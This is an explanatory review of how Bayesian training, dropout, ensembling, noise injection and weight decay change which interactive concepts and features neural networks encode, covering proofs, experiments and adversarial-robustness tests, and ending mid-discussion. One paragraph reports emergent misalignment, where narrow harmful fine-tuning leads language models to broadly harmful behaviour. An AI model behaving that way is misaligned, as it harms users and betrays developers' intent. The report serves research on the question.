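# How uncertainty-aware training changes which concepts a neural network encodes

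## What counts as a concept in a network, and what is uncertainty-aware training?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. It turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. Ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that fits the outputs to a set of examples. Uncertainty-aware training loosely refers to methods for finding a network that also performs well when its weights, inputs or internal units are uncertain. These methods include Bayesian inference, dropout, ensembling and noise injection. Weight decay, which is older and simpler, is related to them through probability theory. Engineers mostly use these methods to reduce overfitting (fitting accidents of the training examples) or to get reliable confidence estimates.

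As a side effect, the methods also change which patterns a network learns. Under constant disturbance, a network has difficulty retaining patterns that depend on many parts of the input at once or that break down when the input shifts slightly. If the effect is strong enough, developers might use it deliberately to keep brittle or unwanted patterns out of a model. Whether that could work depends a good deal on what a "pattern" or "concept" is. Researchers use two quite different definitions, one based on how the output responds to the input and the other on what happens inside the network.

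### Interactive concepts

The first definition needs only the ability to run the network on inputs with pieces missing. Take an input made of n variables, say patches of an image or words of a sentence. Masking a variable means replacing its value with an uninformative one. Write x_T for the input in which only the variables in the set T keep their real values, and v(x_T) for the network's score on it, usually the log odds of the correct label. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, define the interaction effect of a set of variables S as

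I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(x_T)

where |S| is the number of variables in S. The formula comes from cooperative game theory, where its name is the Harsanyi dividend and it measures what a coalition of players earns beyond the earnings of its smaller coalitions.

Suppose there are two variables, and the score is 0 with both masked, 1 with either one alone, and 5 with both present. Then I({1, 2}) = 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. Each variable adds 1 by itself, and having both adds another 3. If the joint score were 2, the interaction would be 0, because the network would just be adding two separate pieces of evidence. If it were 1.5, the interaction would be −0.5, which suggests that the two variables partly duplicate each other. With three variables, the sum has eight terms: the full score, minus the three pair scores, plus the three single scores, minus the score with everything masked.

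An interactive concept is a set S of variables whose effect is too large to ignore, and its order is the number of variables in S. It behaves like a logical AND. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that recognises a dog's face from three image regions jointly, so masking any one of them removes the whole contribution.

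The effects always add up to the output. In the two-variable case, 0 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, and the same paper proves that the sum works for every way of masking the input. There are 2^n subsets and 2^n masked inputs, so this identity is a matter of algebra and would hold for an untrained network too. The empirical claim is that only a few of the effects are large. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) tested this on image classifiers, a classifier of 3D shapes, and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each image or prompt was split into ten variables, and both AND and OR relations were allowed, which makes about 2,000 possible effects per input. Depending on the model, an average of 10 to 79 effects were large enough to count, and the 100 strongest reproduced the scores on all masked versions almost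 perfectly (R² of 0.997). Some of this sparsity comes from the method, because the fitting procedure searches for the sparsest explanation, but a short list of effects that predicts a thousand masked outputs is still a finding about the network.

The definition leaves several choices to the researcher, including the variables and the uninformative value used to mask them. There cannot be many variables, because with 25 image blocks a full calculation would need about 33 million masked copies of each image. Zhang and colleagues therefore merged blocks down to 13 for one of their tests. To mask a variable, Ren, Deng and colleagues push it a fixed distance towards its average over the dataset, while Zhang and colleagues replace a word's internal representation with a baseline one. A different mask gives different scores and possibly different concepts. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN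 Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) acknowledges that no theory guarantees that the concepts match human ones.

### Features as directions

The second definition concerns the network's activations, the numbers that its internal units (neurons) produce on a given input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if there were a direction for gender. The paper says that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily, and it tries three definitions before settling loosely on a property to which a large enough network would reliably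 devote its own neuron.

Real networks are often not large enough, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Superposition is the proposed explanation: the network represents more features than a layer has neurons, so the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to show that this can happen. A list of n feature values, x, passes through a bottleneck of m units, with m smaller than n, and the model then tries to rebuild the list:

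h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction the model assigns to one feature, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features. The experimenters control how often each feature is absent (zero).

In the smallest case, two features share a single unit, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. If only the first feature is on, x = (1, 0), then h = 1 and Wᵀh = (1, −1). ReLU sets the −1 to 0, which recovers x exactly, and the second feature alone is recovered in the same way. If both are on, x = (1, 1), they cancel, so h = 0 and both are lost. Sharing a unit therefore works well only when the features rarely occur together.

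In the version with five features and two units, when all the features were usually present, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model represented four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also produces a signal of about 0.3 for each of its neighbours, which the model uses negative offsets to filter out. Elhage and colleagues describe a trade-off between feature benefit (representing one more feature lowers the error) and interference (overlap raises it). They also say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

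In a real network nobody has a list of the features to start from. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations a as a combination of many candidate features, few of them active at once:

z = ReLU(W_enc a + b)

a′ = W_dec z

loss = ‖a − a′‖² + λ Σ|z_i|

The columns of W_dec are the candidate directions, the numbers z_i are their strengths, and the last term pushes most of the z_i to zero. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses such a dictionary to estimate the number of features. It takes each feature's share p_i of the total activation, computes the entropy H = −Σ p_i log p_i, and calls e^H the number of effective features. Five features with equal shares give exactly 5, and the number falls towards 1 if one of them carries nearly all the activation. Dividing e^H by the number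 of neurons gives a measure of superposition, which the paper uses, for example, to compare networks trained with and without dropout.

The number of features counted in a network depends on the dictionary used to find them. In a survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that the loss rewards faithful reconstruction with few active features, and that separate evidence is needed to show that these are the features the network really uses. The dictionary can also split one feature into several. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may be split into separate entries for commas, periods and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. The features found also depend partly on chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible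 Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. The features that failed to reappear were mostly rare triggers such as word fragments, and removing them had little effect on the network's predictions, which is somewhat reassuring.

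The same network can contain different concepts under the two definitions. A direction that is active only when eyes, nose and mouth are all visible is one feature and also an interactive concept of order three. A direction that tracks the average brightness of 100 patches is also one feature, but if the score rises linearly with it, the patches' contributions add up and every interaction above order one is zero. The effect of a training method on features therefore can't be inferred from its effect on high-order interactive concepts, or vice versa.

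### Five training methods

**Variational Bayesian training.** A Bayesian network keeps a probability distribution over its weights. In principle this is the posterior, the distribution that follows from a prior belief about the weights and the training data D. Computing it exactly is hopeless for any network of useful size, so the mean-field variational version approximates it with an independent Gaussian for each weight, with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, train this distribution q by minimising

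−E_{w∼q}(log P(D | w)) + KL(q(w) ‖ P(w))

The first term is the expected data loss over weights drawn from q. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q differs from the prior P. Each training step draws fresh weights, w = μ + σε with ε standard Gaussian noise, and adjusts both μ and σ. The network thus learns how much noise each weight can tolerate. Its prediction is the average of the probabilities produced by several sets of sampled weights.

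**Dropout.** At each training step, dropout sets every unit (or every input) to zero with probability p, the dropout rate. If h is the list of activations in a layer, the next layer receives

m ⊙ h / (1 − p)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and each entry of the mask m is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The division keeps the average activation where it was. Normally the mask is absent once training is over.

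**Ensembling.** Here one trains M networks separately, typically from different random starting points, and averages their predictions:

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ_k p(y | x, w_k)

Blundell and colleagues liken their Bayesian network to an infinite ensemble whose members share one learned distribution, whereas the members of an ordinary ensemble share nothing except, usually, the data.

**Noise injection.** The training procedure adds random noise to each input before the network processes it, and minimises the expected loss

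E_ε ℓ(f(x + ε; w), y), with ε ∼ N(0, σ²I)

where f is the network, ℓ the loss and y the correct output. The noise can equally go into the activations of a hidden layer.

**Weight decay.** This adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the ordinary loss L(w):

L(w) + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

In plain gradient descent, the penalty shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient from the data keeps offsetting the shrinkage.

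The first four of these methods all call for a solution that works on average, over disturbances or over alternative weights. For squared error the consequence is easy to write down. If v is the network's output under a random disturbance and y the target, then

E(y − v)² = (y − E(v))² + Var(v)

so an output that is right on average but swings about under the disturbance still incurs a loss equal to its variance. Training can lower that loss by relying less on whatever causes the swings. Ren, Deng and colleagues build their proof that Bayesian networks tend to avoid high-order concepts on this sort of pressure. Ensembles are the odd case. They average over alternative weights too, but only when making predictions, and no member ever trains under a disturbance on the others' account.

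Weight decay involves no averaging at all. It joins the group through the prior. By Bayes' rule the log posterior is log P(D | w) + log P(w) plus a constant, and if the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance s², then −log P(w) is ‖w‖²/(2s²) plus another constant. So minimising the data loss with a squared-weight penalty finds the single most probable setting of the weights, with λ = 1/s². The same penalty sits inside the variational objective. For one weight and a standard Gaussian prior, the divergence works out as

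½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

and the μ² part is weight decay on the mean, as *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) observes. The −log σ² part has no counterpart in ordinary weight decay. It grows without limit as σ approaches zero, which makes it expensive for the network to be certain of a weight, and that is what keeps the noise switched on during Bayesian training. A network with weight decay has small weights but never has to cope with disturbed ones.

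### Simple, robust, generalising, wanted

Simple, robust, generalisable and wanted are four different properties of a concept. A concept is simple if its order is low. It is robust if it still predicts correctly after a small disturbance, and it generalises if it works on new examples of the same kind as the training data. It is wanted if the people building or using the network meant the network to rely on it. Only this last property depends on anyone's intentions, and uncertainty-aware training directly affects only simplicity and robustness.

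Simplicity and generalisation do tend to go together. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a dataset and asked which interactive concepts of one copy also turned up in the other. Over 70% of the total effect of first-order concepts was shared, against about 33% at order six. That is a strong tendency with plenty of exceptions at both ends. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) likewise finds better generalisation and robustness in networks pushed towards low orders, though networks pushed towards high orders were better at capturing structure. (Its "order" is a slightly different quantity, the amount of surrounding context that an interaction between two variables depends on.)

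The difference between generalising and being robust is more dramatic. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, consider labels y of +1 or −1 and call a feature f useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an adversary picks the worst small change to each input. To test whether brittle features, which are useful but not robust, are enough to learn from on their own, they altered each training image imperceptibly so that an existing classifier mistook it for another class, then relabelled it with that wrong class. The new dataset looks mislabelled to a human, but a fresh network trained on it reached good accuracy on unaltered test images. The brittle features were therefore real regularities in the data, and removing them would lower accuracy on that test. Some other adversarial examples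 exploit a blind spot in one particular network and carry no useful feature, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates these out. The definition of robustness here also requires a feature to survive the worst small change, whereas most of the training methods above use random disturbances, which are easier to survive on average.

A concept can pass all three technical tests and still be the wrong one. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network could solve the task by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules work perfectly on new images made the same way, and nothing in the data marks shape as the right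 one. The network learned location, and could only guess at random once stars and moons could appear anywhere. Adding a little noise to the pixels would hardly have helped, since a noisy star is still in the same corner. In the paper's medical example, a pneumonia detector had similarly learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the X-ray.

Some researchers take cases like these as a reason to distrust simplicity. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) assume that a very simple solution to a real-world problem probably won't work in other settings. They train a deliberately limited network to find the easy answers, then use its predictions to steer a larger network towards deeper ones. This is close to the opposite of the bias that uncertainty-aware training introduces. People would also want to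 keep some complex concepts. For example, a warning that a drug is dangerous only in combination with a second drug and a particular kidney condition is a third-order concept, because it is useless if any of the three parts is missing.

Language models can also learn a robust concept that nobody intended. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but this requires an extra term in the loss. The general misbehaviour reaches a lower loss and is more robust to perturbation. If that is right, a preference for robust solutions would favour the worse outcome. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) considers it an open question why narrow training has such broad effects, because the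 competing accounts rest on different data, models and training setups and nobody can yet test them against each other.

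## Why do uncertain weights weaken complex concepts?

A mean-field variational network samples new weights at every training step, so whatever it learns has to work despite random variation in those weights. Ren, Deng and colleagues argue that interactive concepts are less robust to this variation when they involve more input variables. They first show that the variation acts much like noise on the input. They then prove that this noise disturbs high-order concepts (those with many input variables) most, and that the network learns concepts only weakly when noise disturbs them.

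### From noisy weights to noisy inputs

For a single weight, moving the noise from the weight to the input is simple algebra. If a unit computes h = wx, and the weight is w = μ + sε with ε standard Gaussian noise, then

h = (μ + sε)x = μ(x + (sx/μ)ε)

so the unit behaves as if it had a fixed weight μ and a noisy input. With many weights and several layers the two are no longer exactly equivalent, and Ren and colleagues checked by experiment how close they come.

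The surrogate for a trained Bayesian network was an ordinary network that used the Bayesian network's mean weights. Gaussian noise was added to the surrogate's inputs, and its variance was tuned until the first layer's features varied as they did in the Bayesian network. With that noise kept in place, more was added to the first layer's features to match the second layer, and so on up to the last. The remaining mismatch at the last layer, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.16 for a five-layer network on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), compared with 21.38 for a crude baseline that gives every feature the same Gaussian distribution. For LeNet, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 photographs, the errors were 0.06 and 19.68. Results on two tabular datasets, Census and TV news, were similar. The baseline is easy to beat, but the surrogate's errors are also small in absolute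 terms.

However, the surrogate imitates a Bayesian network that has already finished training. The rest of the argument depends on a stronger claim, that training with noisy weights leads to roughly the same concepts as training with noisy inputs. Ren and colleagues assume this without testing it separately.

### Why noise hurts large concepts most

Let τ be the fixed distance by which Ren and colleagues push a variable to mask it, and rescale each variable so that 1 is its real value and 0 its masked one. Noise ε_i with standard deviation σ then turns the 1 into 1 + ε_i/τ. In the simplest case, which keeps only the lowest term of a Taylor expansion, the activation of a concept S is the product

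C_S = Π_{i∈S} (1 + ε_i/τ)

This is a soft version of AND, because a zero anywhere makes the whole product zero. The factors are independent, each with mean 1 and mean square 1 + (σ/τ)². The product therefore has mean 1 and variance

Var(C_S) = (1 + (σ/τ)²)^|S| − 1

which grows with the order |S|.

Now let the network's output be v = Σ U_S C_S, where U_S is the strength of concept S, and let training minimise the expected squared error E(y − v)². At the minimum the derivative with respect to each U_S is zero. If the activations of different concepts are independent, this gives

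0 = E[C_S(y − v)] = E(C_S)·(y − E(v)) − U_S·Var(C_S)

U_S = (y − E(v)) · E(C_S)/Var(C_S)

Since y − E(v) is the same for every concept, a concept's best-fitting strength is proportional to its mean activation divided by the variance.

When σ/τ = 0.5, a first-order concept has variance 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, and a fifth-order concept has variance 1.25⁵ − 1, or about 2.05. Both have mean 1, so the network learns the fifth-order concept about one-eighth as strongly. If these were the only two concepts and the target were 1, their strengths would be 0.73 and 0.09. The average output would be 0.82 rather than 1, because strengthening the concepts further would increase the variance more than it reduced the squared error.

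The size of the effect depends on the noise. At σ/τ = 0.1, the ratio between the same two concepts is about 5, roughly the ratio of their orders. The exponential growth that Ren and colleagues emphasise only becomes visible when the noise is larger. But their derivation ignores noise greater than τ, and at σ/τ = 0.5 each variable exceeds that limit about 5% of the time, so the example above is near the edge of where the formula is reliable.

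Real concepts also contain higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion. Ren and colleagues prove that the variance of each such term rises with the number of variables in it. But a whole concept is a weighted sum of many terms, and they describe the weights as "usually chaotic", so the claim that a concept's sensitivity grows exponentially is only approximate.

They checked this by adding noise to the inputs of trained networks and by sampling different weights from trained Bayesian networks. In both cases, the variance of the measured interactions rose exponentially with order. Some of that rise comes from the measure itself, as a lemma in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* shows (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; "DNN" stands for deep neural network). An interaction of order k adds and subtracts 2^k outputs. If each output carries independent noise of variance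 σ², the interaction has variance 2^k σ², which is 2σ² at order one and 32σ² at order five, whatever the network has learned. In practice, the noise in different masked outputs is partly shared and the shared part cancels, but high-order interactions are still harder to measure than low-order ones.

### What the experiments compared

In the main experiments, Ren and colleagues measured the average strength of concepts, |I(S)|, at each order. They used plain fully connected networks on MNIST, Census and TV news, and LeNet on CIFAR-10. They cut each CIFAR-10 image into 64 patches, used 12 patches from the center as the input variables, and masked the other 52. For the Bayesian networks, they averaged the predictions of ten sampled networks.

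They set up three comparisons:

- A trained Bayesian network against the same network with its uncertainty removed, so that only the mean weights remained.
- A trained ordinary network against the same network with uncertainty added. Every weight in a layer received the average variance of that layer in the Bayesian network.
- An ordinary LeNet and a Bayesian LeNet, trained separately on CIFAR-10 and compared at the same training accuracy.

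High-order concepts were much weaker in the Bayesian network in every comparison. But adding or removing uncertainty in a finished network shows that averaging over randomly perturbed weights weakens these concepts, which would happen even if the network had learned them well. Only the separately trained LeNets test whether uncertainty during training changes what a network learns, and they cover one small architecture and one dataset.

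That comparison has two problems. First, the Bayesian score averages ten networks, while the ordinary score comes from one. Averaging shrinks the noise specific to each draw of weights, by a factor of about three if the draws are independent, and high-order interactions contain the most of this noise. An average of ten ordinary networks would have been a fairer control. Second, the strengths are in raw log odds, so a less confident network tends to have weaker concepts at every order, and two networks with equal training accuracy can differ a lot in confidence. In later work on training, the same research group divides by the overall strength to remove this kind of effect.

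### Order, generalisation and attacks

Ren and colleagues do not see weaker high-order concepts as clearly a disadvantage, because high-order concepts tend to generalise poorly and to be vulnerable to adversarial attack. To measure generalisation, they trained ordinary eight-layer networks on the two tabular datasets. For each class, they averaged every concept's effect over the training examples and, separately, over the test examples. They then scored each order by the overlap between the two sets of averages (the sum of the smaller values divided by the sum of the larger). A score of 1 means the two sets are identical.

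| Order of concept | Census | TV news |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

The decline is steady on both datasets, although the extra measurement noise at high orders probably accounts for some of it. The overlap of 0.38 at order nine on Census means a fair share of the complex concepts carried over to new examples.

The evidence on attacks is thinner. Ren and colleagues rely mainly on a 2021 study from the same group, which found that adversarial attacks mostly affect high-order interactions, under a slightly different definition. They also ran their own test using projected gradient descent, which searches in small steps for the most damaging change to an input within a fixed limit. Under attack, the Bayesian network was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, with 77.5% against 75.2% on Census and 53.5%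 against 50.5% on TV news. The ordinary network was again the Bayesian network with its weights fixed at their means, so the gain comes from keeping the weights uncertain at prediction time. We can't tell from this comparison whether Bayesian training left the network with fewer fragile concepts.

### How far the proof reaches

The derivation considers one input at a time, which I think is its most important limitation.

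On a single input, every concept is present, so any of them can supply the required score, and training can favour the most stable. Across a whole dataset, concepts are not interchangeable in this way. In the earlier example of the three-part drug warning, no sum of single-variable effects gives the right answer for every patient. The proof therefore describes which concepts training favours when several would work, but it doesn't cover cases where only a complex concept will.

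Ren and colleagues also concede that if the task requires a complex concept, a Bayesian network can reduce its weight uncertainty, and with no uncertainty left it is an ordinary network. The −log σ² term in the variational objective penalizes this reduction. With a standard Gaussian prior, lowering the standard deviation of one weight from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the penalty by about 1.5, in units of log likelihood. Doing the same for 100 weights would raise it by about 150. This penalty applies once for the whole training set, whereas the benefit grows with every example that needs the concept. If the concept improves the log likelihood of each such example by 0.5, the benefit offsets the penalty after about 300 examples. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that Bayesian training can keep a complex concept that is common in the data and is more likely to lose a rare one.

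The explanation also depends on the assumption that concepts are independent. Suppose the score should be 1 if either of two variables is present. The interaction formula then gives each variable an effect of +1 and the pair an effect of −1, so the output is C₁ + C₂ − C₁₂. At σ/τ = 0.5, the three activations have variances of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.56. If they were independent, the output would have a variance of 1.06. But they vary together and mostly cancel, which leaves 1 − ε₁ε₂/τ², with a variance of only 0.06. Here the second-order concept makes the output steadier, so penalising variance gives no reason to weaken it. Ren and colleagues justify the independence assumption by arguing that two concepts usually overlap little. That may hold for small concepts, but about 94% of pairs of subsets drawn from ten variables share at least one variable.

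The results have three other limitations. The proof uses squared error, while the experiments train classifiers with a different loss. The networks are small by current standards. The results apply only to mean-field variational networks, not to exact Bayesian inference or dropout, although dropout has a similar effect on interactions for different reasons.

### Does order measure complexity?

The order of a concept depends on how the researcher divides up the input. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, give the example of "raining cats and dogs", where four words jointly push a network towards the meaning of heavy rain. That is a fourth-order interaction, although English speakers know the phrase as a single memorised expression. In their language-model experiments, Zhang, Ren and Lou treat a whole phrase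 as one variable, which would make the idiom first-order. Similarly, cutting an image into finer patches raises the order of the same face. A pattern inside one patch is first-order, however intricate it is.

The AND-only measure can also make simple rules look complicated. For example, the rule "at least one of these ten words is present" still holds after nine of the words disappear, but writing it as a sum of AND terms takes all 1,023 combinations of the words, up to order ten. Later papers from the group add OR interactions, which reduce the rule to a single term, but that term still has order ten. A high-order AND concept does depend on many separate parts at once, but it may not be complex in the everyday sense.

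Ren, Zhang and colleagues cite two general criticisms of methods that explain a network after training. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin warned that inaccurate explanations could do harm in high-stakes decisions, and Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues called explanations made after training a false hope for medical decisions. The difficulty for interactions is that a simple model can reproduce a network's outputs without using the same patterns as the network.

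In reply, the group points to a proof in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) that the Harsanyi dividend is the only measure whose effects add up to the output for every masking. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) shows that dividing each dividend equally among the variables involved gives the Shapley value, a standard way of assigning credit to single variables. Zhang, Ren and Lou also found that the same interactions recur across inputs. In photographs of people with glasses, the 100 most common of about 1,000 possible interactions covered 83% of the strong interactions in a typical image. For 3D models of motorbikes, the figure was 69%.

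Recurrence is the most persuasive of these replies, since an artefact of one input would be unlikely to appear in others. The uniqueness proof is less helpful than it may seem, because it applies only to AND interactions. Once OR interactions are allowed, the output can be split between the two kinds in many ways, and researchers choose the sparsest. Earlier proofs that interactions are sparse also assumed that the network encodes no very complex ones. Zhang, Ren and Lou replace that assumption with two milder conditions, that the average score rises as more variables become visible and that it rises smoothly. They accept that AND and OR interactions are not the only way to represent what a network does. The replies come from the same group that developed the measure, so independent tests would be valuable.

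### Complex concepts fade, then return

The same ideas led to an account of how ordinary, non-Bayesian networks train. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tracked interactions during the training of seven networks on six datasets of images, text and 3D shapes. Before training, most of the interaction strength is at medium orders, largely because there are more possible groups of medium size. Ten variables, for example, form 252 groups of five but only ten groups of one, so random effects are concentrated at medium orders. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions fade and low-order ones grow. In the second phase, interactions of gradually increasing order return. Shortly after this phase begins, the gap between training loss and test loss starts to widen, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

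Zhang, Lin and colleagues say that test accuracy keeps rising during the second phase, and that the network learns generalisable and overfitted features at the same time. A method that blocked all the later interactions would therefore lose some useful ones.

To explain the two phases, Ren, Zhang and colleagues treat training as a process in which noise on the network's parameters gradually diminishes. They fit the interactions to the outputs for all maskings of an input, which is an improvement on fitting a single output, because different concepts are then present in different maskings. If w_T is the strength of interaction T, the noise turns the loss into

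(average squared error over all maskings) + σ² Σ_T 2^|T| w_T²

The second term is a penalty that doubles with every extra variable. When σ is large, this penalty suppresses almost all interactions except low-order ones. As σ falls, the network can encode higher-order interactions, and at σ = 0 it reaches its final set.

The predicted distributions matched the measured ones well across image, text and 3D-shape networks. However, the researchers took the final interactions from the trained network itself and chose the σ that gave the best match at each stage. The match therefore shows that the measured distributions look like those falling noise would produce, but not that noise in the parameters really falls. If the account is right, a Bayesian network resembles an ordinary network whose training stopped partway through the second phase, because the Bayesian network's weight noise never reaches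 zero. Early stopping might then give some of the same effect with much less computation.

Zhang, Ren and Lou saw the two phases again in an image classifier that they trained for 256 epochs (passes through the data). After eight epochs its interactions were mainly first- and second-order, and the more complex ones grew later. They trained this network with a small amount of weight decay, which evidently did not prevent the complex interactions from returning.

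*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the total strength of generalisable interactions declines steadily with order, while that of non-generalisable ones peaks at medium orders. As evidence, Cheng and colleagues added random noise to the weights of trained image networks and, separately, adversarial changes to the inputs. Both produced new interactions whose strength peaked at medium orders, as did training into the overfitting phase. This is consistent with the table above, which compares how well concepts of each order carry over, whereas Cheng and colleagues add up strength within an order, and more concepts are possible at medium orders. They stress that this is a general trend. It doesn't predict whether a particular interaction will generalise, so removing concepts by order alone would remove some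 that generalise and leave some that don't.

### Language models

Something similar happens when developers fine-tune language models. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked the interactions between words in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion parameters during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. Within roughly the first 1,000 steps, fine-tuning removed many interactions, most of them high-order. The positive and negative effects of the removed interactions almost cancelled, and almost none of these interactions appeared in a second language model used for comparison. The remaining interactions were mostly low-order, and in most cases the second model shared more than half of them. With further training, many new high-order interactions appeared, again largely cancelling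 one another, and the gap between training and test loss grew.

The researchers also predicted the next word from one type of interaction at a time. The surviving interactions gave a lower test loss than either the removed ones or those that appeared late. This difference in loss is better evidence than order alone that the removed interactions were mostly noise.

Whether two models share an interaction is a less certain test of its quality. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) likewise counts an interaction as shared if both models have it and it pushes the prediction in the same direction in each. But two models can share a mistake, and one can encode useful knowledge that the other lacks, especially if that knowledge is rare. Zhang, Ren and Lou compared two pairs of language models and found the most sharing at orders one and two, but interactions of orders eight to ten were too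 scarce for firm conclusions.

These experiments extend the connection between order and generalisation to language models of moderate size. They used ordinary training, without weight uncertainty, so they do not test whether Bayesian training would weaken complex concepts in such models.

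## Do Bayesian networks hold up better on disturbed or shifted inputs?

If Bayesian training removes brittle concepts, a Bayesian network should stay accurate when someone tampers with its inputs or when the data change. In a small test under attack, Ren and colleagues saw gains of only two or three percentage points. Other researchers who have studied the question directly disagree, partly because some early tests contained mistakes.

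### Why attacks might fail

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the change to the pixels that increases the error fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Ren and colleagues used, follows this gradient in many small steps. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, proved that in an idealised limit the gradient averages to zero over the posterior, so it no longer shows an attacker how to change the pixels.

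The proof assumes that the data lie on a surface inside the much larger space of possible inputs, since most arrangements of pixels don't form a recognisable image. A network that is perfectly accurate everywhere on the surface has zero loss there, so the gradient of its loss along the surface is also zero. Any remaining gradient points off the surface, towards inputs that never occur in the data. For every network that fits the data and has an off-surface gradient v at some point, there is another that fits equally well and has the gradient −v. If the prior favours neither, the two are equally probable and their gradients cancel when averaged.

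This requires unlimited data, a network large enough to represent any such function, an uninformative prior and the exact posterior. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, gave a more explicit proof for infinitely wide networks, assuming the data surface is flat. They also tested finite networks on points along a line in a plane. With 512 hidden units, the average gradient off the line was 0.12 for an ordinary network and between 0.01 and 0.05 for Bayesian networks, depending on the assumed noise in the targets.

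Bortolussi and colleagues point out that only the average gradient vanishes. Individual networks drawn from the posterior can still have large gradients off the surface. So even where the theorem holds, averaging cancels the brittle sensitivities in the prediction but doesn't remove them from the sampled networks.

Bortolussi and colleagues reported that Bayesian networks resisted PGD attacks better than an ordinary network on MNIST. The attacks failed on 86% of test images against a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method that draws weights from something close to the exact posterior. They failed on 51% against a mean-field network and 33% against the ordinary one. The HMC network was less accurate on clean images, at 91% compared with 98% for the ordinary network.

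Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2022), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, extended the argument to relevance maps, which score each pixel by its contribution to the prediction. In the same idealised limit, a map averaged over the posterior depends only on directions in which real data vary. They compared the highest-scoring pixels before and after an attack, and found that in ordinary networks these pixels often changed even when the predicted label did not. Bayesian networks had more stable maps on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), but the gain on CIFAR-10 was modest. Of the favourable results, this one is the most relevant to concepts because it concerns which parts of the input a network uses.

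### What went wrong in the tests

A test of a network's robustness should use attacks designed for that network. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, reported much higher robustness for a Bayesian network, but the attacks they used were designed for an ordinary one. An attacker who knows the Bayesian network can design more effective attacks against it.

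In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code behind four earlier studies that claimed Bayesian networks were robust to attacks or could detect them, including those by Carbone, Bortolussi and their co-authors. In all four, the Bayesian network applied softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities, and the attack software then applied it again. With ten classes, the second softmax squeezes the probability of the correct class into a range from about 0.09 to 0.23, so the attacker's loss is nearly the same for a confident right answer as for a confident wrong one.

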